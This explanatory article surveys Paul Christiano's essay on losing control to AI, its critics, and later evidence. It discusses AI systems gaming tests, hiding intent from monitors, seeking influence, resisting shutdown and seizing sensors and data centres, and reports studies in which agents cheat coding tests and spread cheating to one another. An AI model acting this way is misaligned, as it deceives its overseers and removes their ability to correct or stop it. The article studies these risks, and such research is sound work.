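# Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" and his scenarios of losing control to AI

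## The 2019 post and its first scenario: society steered by what can be measured

*What failure looks like* is a short essay by Paul Christiano about how humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence (AI). Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted it on 17 March 2019 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for people who study the risks of AI. In the first of its two scenarios, society comes to pursue whatever it can easily measure, and human intentions gradually stop mattering. In the second, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy and then fail together. Christiano has since revised both scenarios, and in autumn 2026 he warned of a much faster loss of control.

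Both scenarios begin with a failure of what Christiano calls intent alignment. He defined it in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018): an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. An assistant who mistakenly buys apples for someone who would have preferred oranges still counts as aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. On the podcast AXRP (2021) Christiano gave the stock example of misalignment, a machine that wants lots of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. He thought people would more likely than not solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and the essay describes what happens if they don't.

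### The story it set out to replace

The usual picture of an AI catastrophe in 2019 came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prolific writer on the subject. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) quotes a summary of it by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. In this picture, a single system's abilities jump until it outdoes every other system and every human. Its designers give it a simple goal, which it pursues single-handedly in ways they never intended. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on this years earlier, gives a starker version in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, in which a little-known AI suddenly starts improving very fast and takes over the world after one weekend.

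Much of the disagreement is about speed. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Bostrom's categories, as listed by the research group AI Impacts, are based on elapsed time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Christiano preferred a definition based on economic growth. He counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles within a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and within a complete eight-year interval before the first two-year interval in which it doubles.

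Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast enough for everyone to notice. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while one that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano expected such a run-up mainly because he thought someone would work out how to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone built the very powerful one, and the slightly worse version would already transform the world.

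| | Sudden takeover (Bostrom, Yudkowsky) | Christiano's first scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days, perhaps a weekend | Years, in which the economy visibly speeds up |
| Number of systems | One | Millions, across companies, police forces and governments |
| Warning signs | Few or none | Many, all open to argument |
| Point of no return | The moment the system gains a decisive advantage | No moment that people can agree on |

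Christiano did not rule out the scenario in the left-hand column. He wrote that if takeoff is fast enough, his expectations start to resemble the caricature, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI lab instead of across the world. When the computer scientist Wei Dai objected in the comments that AI could go wrong in many other ways, Christiano replied that he told the slower story because a "business as usual" version lets people separate doubts about whether any risk exists from doubts about things that would make it worse, such as fast takeoff or war.

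### How measurable goals take over

The argument starts from a difference between goals that can be tested quickly and goals that can't. Anyone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. But no quick test shows whether someone has helped Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, so the helper has to understand what makes a society good and why the advice would serve it. Christiano lists more pairs in *What failure looks like*: lowering reported crime versus preventing crime, raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live well, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources.

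Trial and error already favours the measurable half of each pair. Machine learning increases that advantage, because a computer searches through enormous numbers of possible strategies and keeps those that score well. Christiano later clarified, in response to a common misreading, that people are the ones working by trial and error, while the AI systems may understand the world perfectly well. People cannot see inside the systems, so they must choose among them by results they can measure.

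In this scenario, people build proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, and the proxies gradually stop matching those goals. Companies serve consumers as measured by profit, which eventually comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who try to use their wealth to change the world end up surrounded by advisers who only convince them that they have. The police reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating those who complain. Lawmakers produce laws that seem to address real problems, and the surest way to do that is eventually to weaken the public's ability to see what the problems are.

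For a while people notice such failures and fix them with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions. Then the system grows too complicated for anyone to fix by reasoning alone. Fixing it now takes trial and error, which also needs a measurable objective, so the same problem affects the repair process. By this stage, millions of automated optimizers also resist large-scale reforms, because such reforms would lower their scores.

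People never all agree that control is gone. Many sense that something is wrong, but their attempts at reform are poorly directed. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion stays divided, with some justification, because people really do get richer for a while and the machines' aims don't look obviously worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. The system also optimizes for looking prosperous. Christiano called this outcome "going out with a whimper".

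A calculation made for this report, not taken from Christiano, shows how a proxy can diverge from its target. Suppose a city chooses among 1,000 policies against crime. Each policy has a true benefit, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each also has an independent gaming term, also with mean 0, which changes the policy's score but helps nobody. For example, a policy that makes crime reports tedious to fill in would have a high gaming term. The city sees only the sum of the two terms and picks the policy with the highest sum.

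The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If true benefit and the gaming term each have standard deviation 1, the scores have standard deviation √2 and the winner scores about 4.6. True benefit accounts for half of the variance, so on average it accounts for half of the winning score, or 2.3. If the standard deviation of the gaming term rises to 3, the scores have standard deviation √10 and the winning score rises from 4.6 to about 10.2. But true benefit now accounts for only a tenth of the variance, so the winner's average true benefit falls from 2.3 to 1.0. Searching a million policies instead of 1,000 helps only a little, raising the winning score to about 15.4 and the true benefit to 1.5.

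Even so, the city's expected benefit stays above zero however large the gaming term grows. It can turn negative only if gaming also does harm that the score doesn't register. When the gaming term has a standard deviation of 3, the winner has about 9.2 units of gaming, so the benefit is gone once each unit does a ninth of a unit of harm. Christiano's argument needs harm of this kind. Several of his examples include it (extortion and coercion injure people directly), but a proxy that merely drifts away from its target produces disappointing results rather than a catastrophe.

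*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives a real example of this pattern. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion, which led to widespread underreporting. In one year, by Clarke's account, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Although crime fell, Clarke thinks the pressure on police may have left cities less safe than they would have been without it, since other reforms came in at the same time and gaming the system hurt people, including victims of unrecorded crimes.

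### How long could such a world last?

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, thought that Christiano's phrasing systematically misled readers into believing that no robot army seizes power in these scenarios. He pointed to a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, who took the first scenario to mean that humans become irrelevant, not extinct. Shulman also doubted that a state halfway between keeping control of the future and losing it would be stable, and he expected the world to end up at one of the extremes. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and would largely reverse harms such as Facebook's maximization of clicks. If people had lost the power to reverse those harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

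Christiano agreed that Part I, his label for the first scenario, "is misleading" about how long the scenario would last. He expected possibly catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before the singularity, when technological growth becomes explosive, so the whole period might look brief to an onlooker. He thought the most misleading part was the last sentence of Part I, in which humanity spreads through the stars with its values as one weak force among many. In his view, a robot takeover would follow soon after the events he described, perhaps within about a year.

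Christiano still kept the emphasis, because he thought that by the time robot armies are killing people, the decisions that mattered have already been made. He also thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to act in ways that lead to videos human raters find acceptable. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had described how an AI could tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most routes to tampering pass through stages where a weaker AI could spot the signs, so this defence would fail only late.

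After these concessions, the first scenario describes the last period in which people could still act, rather than a lasting social order. That claim is more modest and more believable. But Shulman's hopeful branch also has a weakness. As the commenter SoerenMind pointed out, somewhat aligned systems may aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment, so their help is useful only if people can check it. Christiano expects that people will become unable to check work they can't understand.

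### Old problems, or present ones?

Tobias Baumann, who studies the long-term risks of AI, asked why powerful AI should make any of this worse. He argued that organizations run by humans also chase what is easy to measure, that societies usually keep the damage within bounds, and that a generally intelligent machine should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not inherently favour measurable goals. He was describing machine learning as it existed, which largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, and he thought that getting past this limitation would amount to solving alignment. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the first scenario read like a description of current events. He thought civilization had little ability left to achieve anything that a short feedback loop cannot measure.

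If Mowshowitz is right, the gap between measure and target should already be visible. One recent study offers a parallel, though only a suggestive one. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. Commits, the individual code changes that GitHub counts, rose by 40% with autocomplete, and the cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Software releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan, and app downloads did not rise to match.

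The start of a "get what you measure" world might look like this, but the same gap could arise without anyone gaming a measure. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to bottlenecks, since humans still do much of the later work and AI substitutes poorly for them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) directly supports this explanation. Across 718 firms, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision when AI agents were in use. Quartz (2026) points out that some of the new code may also not have shipped yet. Bottlenecks are the better explanation on this evidence. They delay or waste useful work, which is a much milder problem than Christiano's scenario of optimizers pushing society somewhere it did not want to go.

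The alignment researcher Rohin Shah expected the first scenario to be resolved more or less by default, because people would use AI to strengthen human reasoning. Christiano accepts that AI may help people enormously, but he is concerned about humans' relative influence. Human reasoning is now the only thing that deliberately steers the future. Once machines can steer it too, humans will have a smaller share of the influence, even if everyone is better off.

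Christiano gave the same answer to an objection from economics. Hanson had pointed to the large literature on the principal-agent problem, which studies what happens when someone hires a helper whose work they cannot fully observe. He argued that it predicts only modest losses, even though its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and he doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with cleverer ministers. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he did not expect unusually large losses while AI systems did their assigned work. They would grow rich from losses of ordinary size, as a rising China does without making Americans poorer, and the danger would come later, from how they used that wealth. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the economic models deal with how much an agent can extract and do not address how it will use its gains. They also found only two papers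 in which the employer reasons less well than the agent.

### Could people take control back?

A bad situation is a catastrophe only if people cannot leave it, and Christiano says little in his essay about why they couldn't. Clarke proposed five mechanisms to explain this. Anyone who gives up a harmful AI system alone is at a competitive disadvantage. For example, a police chief who drops a biased prediction tool may see reported crime rise and their career suffer. Companies that profit from such systems lobby against regulation. People honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, since every published figure looks good. Society comes to depend on the machines, and once it has closed its medical and law schools, it has no one to replace them with. The systems themselves may also resist correction, because correction would lower their scores. Competition, lobbying and disagreement mostly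 explain delay, while dependence and resistance could make the loss permanent. Shah also gave those last two the most weight in his comments on Clarke's essay.

Clarke's closest historical precedent is the colonization of New Zealand. Individual Māori tribes gained from selling land to the British for guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed, but collectively the tribes were losing their country. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of New Zealand for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and once established, they turned to confiscation and war. Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive. This one also doesn't quite fit his argument, because the Māori lost out to people with their own long-term aims and the means to fight for them. That makes it a better guide to AI systems with such aims than to a police department with a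 bad performance target.

Richard Ngo (2021), also an AI safety researcher, challenged that point in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. He distinguished the quick, easily collected feedback that developers use to train a system from the slower, more laborious checks that people can run after deployment. He argued that an AI trained only on the quick feedback would not have learned to game the slower checks, so those checks would expose it. Christiano replied that developers will keep trying training methods until their systems pass the slower checks too. In his view, both kinds of feedback measure how things look to people, which differs from what people really want. Even in a favourable case where training uses human verdicts after a week, later checks use verdicts after a year, and what matters is the verdict after a century, he saw a significant chance of systems that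 pass at one year and go wrong afterwards.

Ngo countered that trial and error over a year is far too slow to shape a system much, and that humans optimize most things through deliberate design and quick tests. The underlying dispute is about how AI systems extend what they learn in training to longer tasks, which Christiano considered a wide-open empirical question. Ngo ended up "much more sympathetic" to the argument, partly because he had first thought it was about narrow tools without goals of their own.

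Another commenter asked why people could not keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems later. Christiano answered that they might keep working and keep failing. Serious investment might come only five to ten years before the singularity, and much of it might fund irrelevant research. When people finally tried to replace the deployed systems, they might find that they couldn't. Or they might never try, because everything would look fine to humans who could no longer perceive or affect what was going on. He called it "an error" to have left this later stage out of the 2019 essay, and he allowed that the whimper might end abruptly. Some of the systems he was imagining would care about the evaluation process itself. He wrote that such a system, taken to the limit, ends up maximizing its own influence, at which point the first scenario begins to merge with the second.

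## The second scenario: influence-seeking systems and sudden collapse

Christiano's second scenario starts from a pattern that existed before computers. Some organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies try to expand their own influence. Those that try tend to gain more of it, so they come to dominate a large system unless competitors or a deliberate effort hold them back. Christiano feared that machine learning would produce the same pattern inside AI systems without anyone intending it.

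Christiano used "influence" to mean more than persuasion, and he counts control of the military as a central example. In a Vox article, Matthews took him to be describing machines that are good at swaying people. Christiano agreed with Shulman that this was a mistake and conceded that his choice of word had probably led to it.

### How training could select for influence

In machine learning, a system's policy determines what it does in each situation. The argument has five steps.

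1. As in the first scenario, training searches over many policies and keeps those that score well. If progress continues, the search will reach policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve goals.
2. A policy that seeks influence will also score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Developers deploy the systems that pass.
3. A wide variety of final goals make influence worth having, while the goal the designers intended is a narrow target. Influence-seeking policies may therefore be more common than the intended kind.
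4. If people then give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting it. Careless testing can make things worse, since an influence-seeker would game whatever standard the testers applied.
5. Checks work only while the checker understands more than the system under inspection. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the checkers must be automated too, and the training that produces them is subject to the same pressure towards influence-seeking.

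The second step can look circular, as the commenter Erich Grunewald pointed out, because training rewards only the score and it is unclear why it would favour a policy for the influence that the score brings. Christiano answered with the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It reasons that a good training score will help it get paperclips, so it earns one, and gradient descent (the repeated small adjustments that train a neural network) may select it. This can happen without training ever rewarding the desire for influence, as long as training can't distinguish this policy from another that behaves the same way until training ends.

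John Maxwell, another commenter, questioned the argument by citing a video of an AI system that collects power-ups in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race properly. If good behaviour is the best route to influence, he asked, why didn't the boat finish the race, win its designers' trust and then go on collecting power-ups forever? Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that emerges inside a system through selection acting on random variation, rather than about systems working out that influence would serve the goal their designers had specified.

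He called this an instance of "optimization daemons", an older idea among alignment researchers. Less than three months after his essay, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published the standard treatment of the idea, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguish the objective developers train a system on from the one the trained system pursues. In what they call deceptive alignment, a system with the wrong objective performs well in training so that training won't change its objective. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the five, commented on Christiano's essay that an agent might seek influence because its internal goal permits it, even if the goal its designers select for does not.

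Hubinger and his co-authors analyse a single trained model. Christiano's claim is broader, since he thought it didn't matter whether the reasoning happened inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. Engineers who keep tweaking an automated company until it performs better are also running a search, and they could select for influence-seeking without noticing.

Christiano finds some reassurance in the fact that training gradually modifies policies that already succeed. A system may therefore learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But if its grasp of the right goal is still imperfect by then, a little more influence-seeking will raise the score just as well as a slightly better grasp of the goal. In the comments, Jan Kulveit suggested another reason for careful optimism: influence-seeking may take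 more computation than straightforward behaviour, in which case pressure to save computation would partly suppress it.

Christiano writes "I don't know" about how often training would produce influence-seekers. He found it very plausible that they would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it. The third step is the weakest part of the argument. The number of goals that could lead to influence-seeking is little evidence of which goals training will find, because training doesn't pick policies at random.

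### From useful services to a cascade

At first, influence-seeking systems gain influence by being useful and appearing harmless. They earn money for their owners, and they give reasonable policy advice so that people will consult them more widely. Now and then one fails badly. An automated corporation, for example, runs off with the money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defends itself when officials try to shut it down. Christiano saw no clear line between these failures and those of the first scenario, where a proxy breaks down.

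People generally understand the danger, but they can't tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive, so they may wait for a clear warning. Christiano noted that if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as that warning.

Eventually society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many of them fail together. At that point the systems have more to gain from holding influence after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate with existing institutions.

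Christiano expected the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible when society was unusually vulnerable. In his scenario, the shock causes a few automated systems to fail, which makes the disturbance larger. Other systems then face conditions increasingly unlike those they were trained on, and they fail too. Frightened people make the situation worse through their own failures. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". To someone living through it, the collapse might look like any other breakdown of a complex society, but the survivors would be left sharing the world with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of.

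A hypothetical example, made up for this report, shows how much correlation between failures can raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a society relies on 100 automated systems, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given month, and cannot recover if 20 or more fail in the same month. If the failures are independent, five systems fail in an average month, and the chance of 20 or more failing is about one in ten million, or roughly one in 800,000 over a year. If a shared trigger makes all 100 fail together, each system still has a 5% chance of failing in a given month, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 5% per month, or about 46% over a year.

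The shared trigger doesn't have to cause most of the failures to be dangerous. If it has a 0.5% chance of striking each month, and the rest of each system's 5% monthly failure risk is independent, the monthly chance of catastrophe is still about one in 200. Past experience would also be a poor guide. If every failure comes from the shared trigger, the society has a 54% chance of going a year without any failures, and inspectors who tested the systems one at a time would find nothing worse than the familiar 5%.

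The arithmetic doesn't identify the trigger. Shared software or a spreading power cut would be enough, but those are accidents, which engineers can address with ordinary measures such as backups and a mix of suppliers. Accidents also leave broken machines that people can repair, whereas Christiano's ending requires machines that still work but no longer cooperate. The shared trigger for these machines is the situation itself, because each system can infer that humans would be unable to recover. Christiano's description of the cascade doesn't separate accidents from this loss of cooperation, which makes the scenario sound more like an industrial accident than it is.

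He also thought that humans could lose control without a visible catastrophe. As police forces, bureaucracies and armies become more automated, a leader's authority comes to depend on a complicated system. Military leaders might one day issue an order and find that nothing happens. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same system, and "at that point the game may be up". Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, could imagine a takeover that relied mostly on persuasion and manipulation, in which any fighting would be mostly between humans.

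Daniel Kokotajlo compared this scenario to the "treacherous turn" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on its makers once they can no longer stop it. He matched the two accounts stage by stage, with covert preparation corresponding to the systems gaming tests, and the takeover to the systems ignoring orders. The commenter Zack M. Davis called the second scenario the classic treacherous turn, but "piecemeal across Society in different systems". This creates a timing problem, because Christiano's systems have to turn at about the same time, whereas a lone superintelligence can choose its moment. The commenter niplav pointed out that each system would be tempted to move before its rivals, and that early movers would alert the humans.

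### Would the systems police each other?

Ngo also objected that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other and strengthen safeguards. He compared them to heads of government. The world might already be unable to recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that does not make this likely, because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate or to bind one another afterwards.

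Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might offer a faster or surer route to influence than working within the rules. The systems might expect humans to take their influence back eventually, or see a chance to seize human property in the confusion. They would not need to agree to act together. Wei Dai's example was China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords in a correlated "military commander failure". Wei Dai thought most of today's leaders hold back from coups because they can't see what they would do afterwards that would be better than using the power they already have.

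The precedent does show that many armed actors can defect together without a plan. Their shared trigger was the central government's loss of control over the armies after President Yuan Shikai died in 1916. The precedent is less helpful for predicting what happens next, because the warlords spent the following decade fighting one another, and AI systems that foresaw such fighting might well prefer Ngo's policing. Still, the warlords' divisions did not protect ordinary Chinese civilians, and divisions among AI systems would not necessarily protect humans.

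Ngo then narrowed the question to whether enough systems could coordinate while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. If alignment stayed unsolved, he expected AI to cross that threshold eventually, but he was quite unsure. It would depend on whether attack or defence had the advantage, how many powerful systems were mostly aligned, and what rules the systems set up among themselves. Wei Dai observed that peace would not be very reassuring anyway, since the systems might leave humans alone only because they expected to end up with most of the universe regardless.

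About a year later, Ngo went back to the essay to find examples of influence-seeking to quote, and found that "it's all very vague". Christiano writes that a few systems go off the rails but never says what they do. Ngo wanted to know whether AI would need to control armies for the failure to be irrecoverable, or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough. He also asked how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop humans from dealing with them one by one. He came to consider the scenario less likely.

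Christiano had already written that any precise vision of the catastrophe would be very unlikely to come true. That is a fair reason not to give a detailed story, but Ngo was asking for the conditions under which the argument holds, and the essay doesn't give them. Shah agreed that the essay was light on concrete details, but still thought its second part was a good abstract description of what he was trying to avert.

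### What learned cheating shows

Researchers can't experiment on an economy full of influence-seekers, but they can study an early ingredient, reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by means its designers did not intend. Specification gaming and reward tampering are closely related terms. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as more serious in today's models than in earlier systems, partly because today's models can reason about how people evaluate them.

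Christiano's argument requires that a bad habit learned in training spread beyond the original task. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examines how cheating learned in training can grow into broader misbehaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites it among several studies in which reward hacking spread to unrelated tasks. These studies are the evidence closest to Christiano's first two steps, because training changes the model. They do not show influence-seeking, since a model can misbehave in many settings without pursuing any one aim across them.

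The fourth step has a small-scale parallel too. In a 2025 experiment that Vaid describes, Bowen Baker and colleagues used a monitor that could detect reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong optimization, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. Training had rewarded them for appearing to behave well, much as Christiano predicted, although their hidden aim was only to pass a coding task.

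Vaid's own 17 experiments, all preregistered, tested how cheating spreads from one agent to another. They used 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to cheat the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents built on the main model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

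Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Another 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

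These results bear on Ngo's policing argument more directly than anything available in 2019. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed no verdict on the cheat, and 82% cheated when the system had already accepted it. So agents can police each other, but in these experiments they mostly had to do so before the system approved the cheat. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

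But Vaid's agents don't look like Christiano's influence-seekers. Their cheating gained them nothing lasting, and the habit faded quickly. Agents that moved on to another problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, and 32% of the time if their first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents given a second problem followed the rule. A method and a sense of permission seem to have spread, rather than a goal.

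Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. A society that used a mixture of models might therefore avoid the worst of the correlated failures, provided the models did not share the same weakness. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so we do not know how often such a chain starts by itself in ordinary work.

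All evidence of this kind, including Maxwell's boat, comes from systems that cheat where their designers can see it, which a patient influence-seeker would not do. Visible cheating shows that training can instil behaviour nobody wanted, but a clean record is much weaker evidence that it has not, because Christiano's influence-seeker would also have a clean record.

Companies that assess their own models therefore have to argue about problems they have not found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent catastrophic harm if they did, so its case depends more on the absence of such misalignment than on containing it. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations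 more often than it believes. The company rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The evaluation group METR examined that part of the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right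 to veto publication but removed nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues did not find an influence-seeking model. They judged the risk low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That is troubling because Christiano's 2019 argument allows for a period in which systems are too unsophisticated to benefit from seeking influence, but gives no reason to expect that period to last.

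## Restatements and successors, 2021 to 2025

In April 2021 Christiano published a longer, more concrete version of his argument, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. It follows the first scenario to its end, when the machines take control by force.

Outer alignment fails when developers reward the wrong thing, as when a company trains a chatbot to earn high customer ratings and customers give high ratings to flattery. Inner alignment fails when developers reward the right thing but the trained system pursues something else. This would happen if the ratings were sound but the chatbot picked up some other aim and pleased customers only while training lasted. The first scenario of 2019 is roughly an outer failure and the second an inner one. For the 2021 story, Christiano assumed that inner alignment had turned out to be a surprisingly small problem, so every system keeps trying to produce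 results that people will judge to be good.

### A world with no bad news

The story opens with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. They design drones and choose investments using forecasts and audits that other AI systems produce. People can still make sense of events at this stage, and many are getting rich. The American defence establishment has no idea what a war would now look like, but it is mainly concerned that the boom should go as fast in the United States as in China.

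Before long nobody can judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so people judge by results, such as companies paying their shareholders, cities surviving in war games, and bank balances rising. Some of the systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory with no revenue colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings. In one war game, drones let the enemy take a city, then corrupt its outgoing communications so that all seems well.

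People fix these problems by penalizing an adviser if its profits later turn out to be fraudulent, auditing the auditors, and backing up each camera with a hundred others. The fixes work, but they only teach the systems to avoid trouble that people will eventually notice. Meanwhile, the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and people notice less and less.

Drones then become able to commit robberies and kidnappings that no one can trace to an owner. Regulators respond with more cameras and elaborate bookkeeping, which keep people safe, though no human really understands how. Some people are still frightened, but a country that shut down its machines alone would become militarily irrelevant. AI watchdogs help for a while, until people can no longer tell a real warning from a bogus one. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate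 it, while the other auditors never find any problem.

No catastrophe appears on camera, because the systems would have forecast and avoided it. In the end, machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. They replace the training data with images of perfect news, so everything is now perfect as far as they can measure.

This version reduces a problem with the second scenario, which required many systems to turn on people at about the same time. Christiano expected the systems to compete with one another constantly. But many of them would score well in a world where people are permanently deceived, so they could all push towards it, perhaps without any explicit agreement. One commenter asked why a system assigned to inspect the others couldn't earn a reward by exposing the deception. Christiano answered that the deception would have to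 depend on things people couldn't understand even after someone had pointed out every catch.

He considered that one of the story's more pessimistic assumptions. He also said that alignment is harder in the story than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He thought one of its least realistic features was that every system's aims extend naturally from its training. Systems that had some other goal and only played along in training would probably turn on people sooner, and extra cameras would do less to stop them. The story's run-up of about three years felt a bit fast to him (his own guess was 3 to 30), and he suspected that a real society would collapse into fraud and recrimination much earlier. Above all, he expected people to make much more progress on alignment, with AI's help,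 than they do in the story.

### The dispute with Andrew Critch

Christiano had written the story some months earlier. He posted it after reading *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published on 31 March 2021. "Multipolar" describes a world with many powerful actors instead of one.

In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Antitrust law doesn't help, because it depends on showing harm to consumers, and goods are plentiful and cheap. By the time everyone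 agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies keep operating until they have used up or ruined the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate and keep up, and both versions ended the same way as the original. He used the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for something that tends to happen regardless of who carries out each step. His everyday example was a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping one person away. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch concluded that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough, and that researchers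 should also work on how AI-run companies and countries could reach agreements to relieve that pressure.

Christiano thought these were stories about ordinary misalignment. He argued that an aligned company would automate, trade and invest as fast as its rivals, but would still pass the proceeds to its shareholders. If oxygen ran short, its systems would work as hard to secure oxygen as other machines worked to secure electricity. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was going wrong. He thought looking after human values would make a company only slightly less efficient, so competition alone would not eliminate the companies that did so.

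Critch replied that the automated chief executive might well give that warning, but the board, afraid of falling behind, would tell it to stop checking in and move faster. Every board would wish the others would slow down, but they would fail to reach a deal. He also objected to treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. A system that is 99.99% aligned may seem good enough, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

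When Critch asked which machines in Christiano's story were misaligned, Christiano said that "every single machine" was. The adviser that chose the Ponzi scheme knew its client would be unhappy to find out. The systems that built the sensor networks deliberately left weaknesses in them. No machine was trying to help people but failing because of how it interacted with the others.

Christiano's argument about the production web, as Critch first wrote it, is stronger than Critch's. Critch says that the companies' true objectives are opaque leftovers from early training, which is misalignment by almost any definition. But his reply about the boards describes a different danger, in which people knowingly give up alignment a little at a time because their competitors are doing the same. Better alignment techniques would reduce how much they give up, but the competitive pressure would remain.

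### Why people don't take the work back

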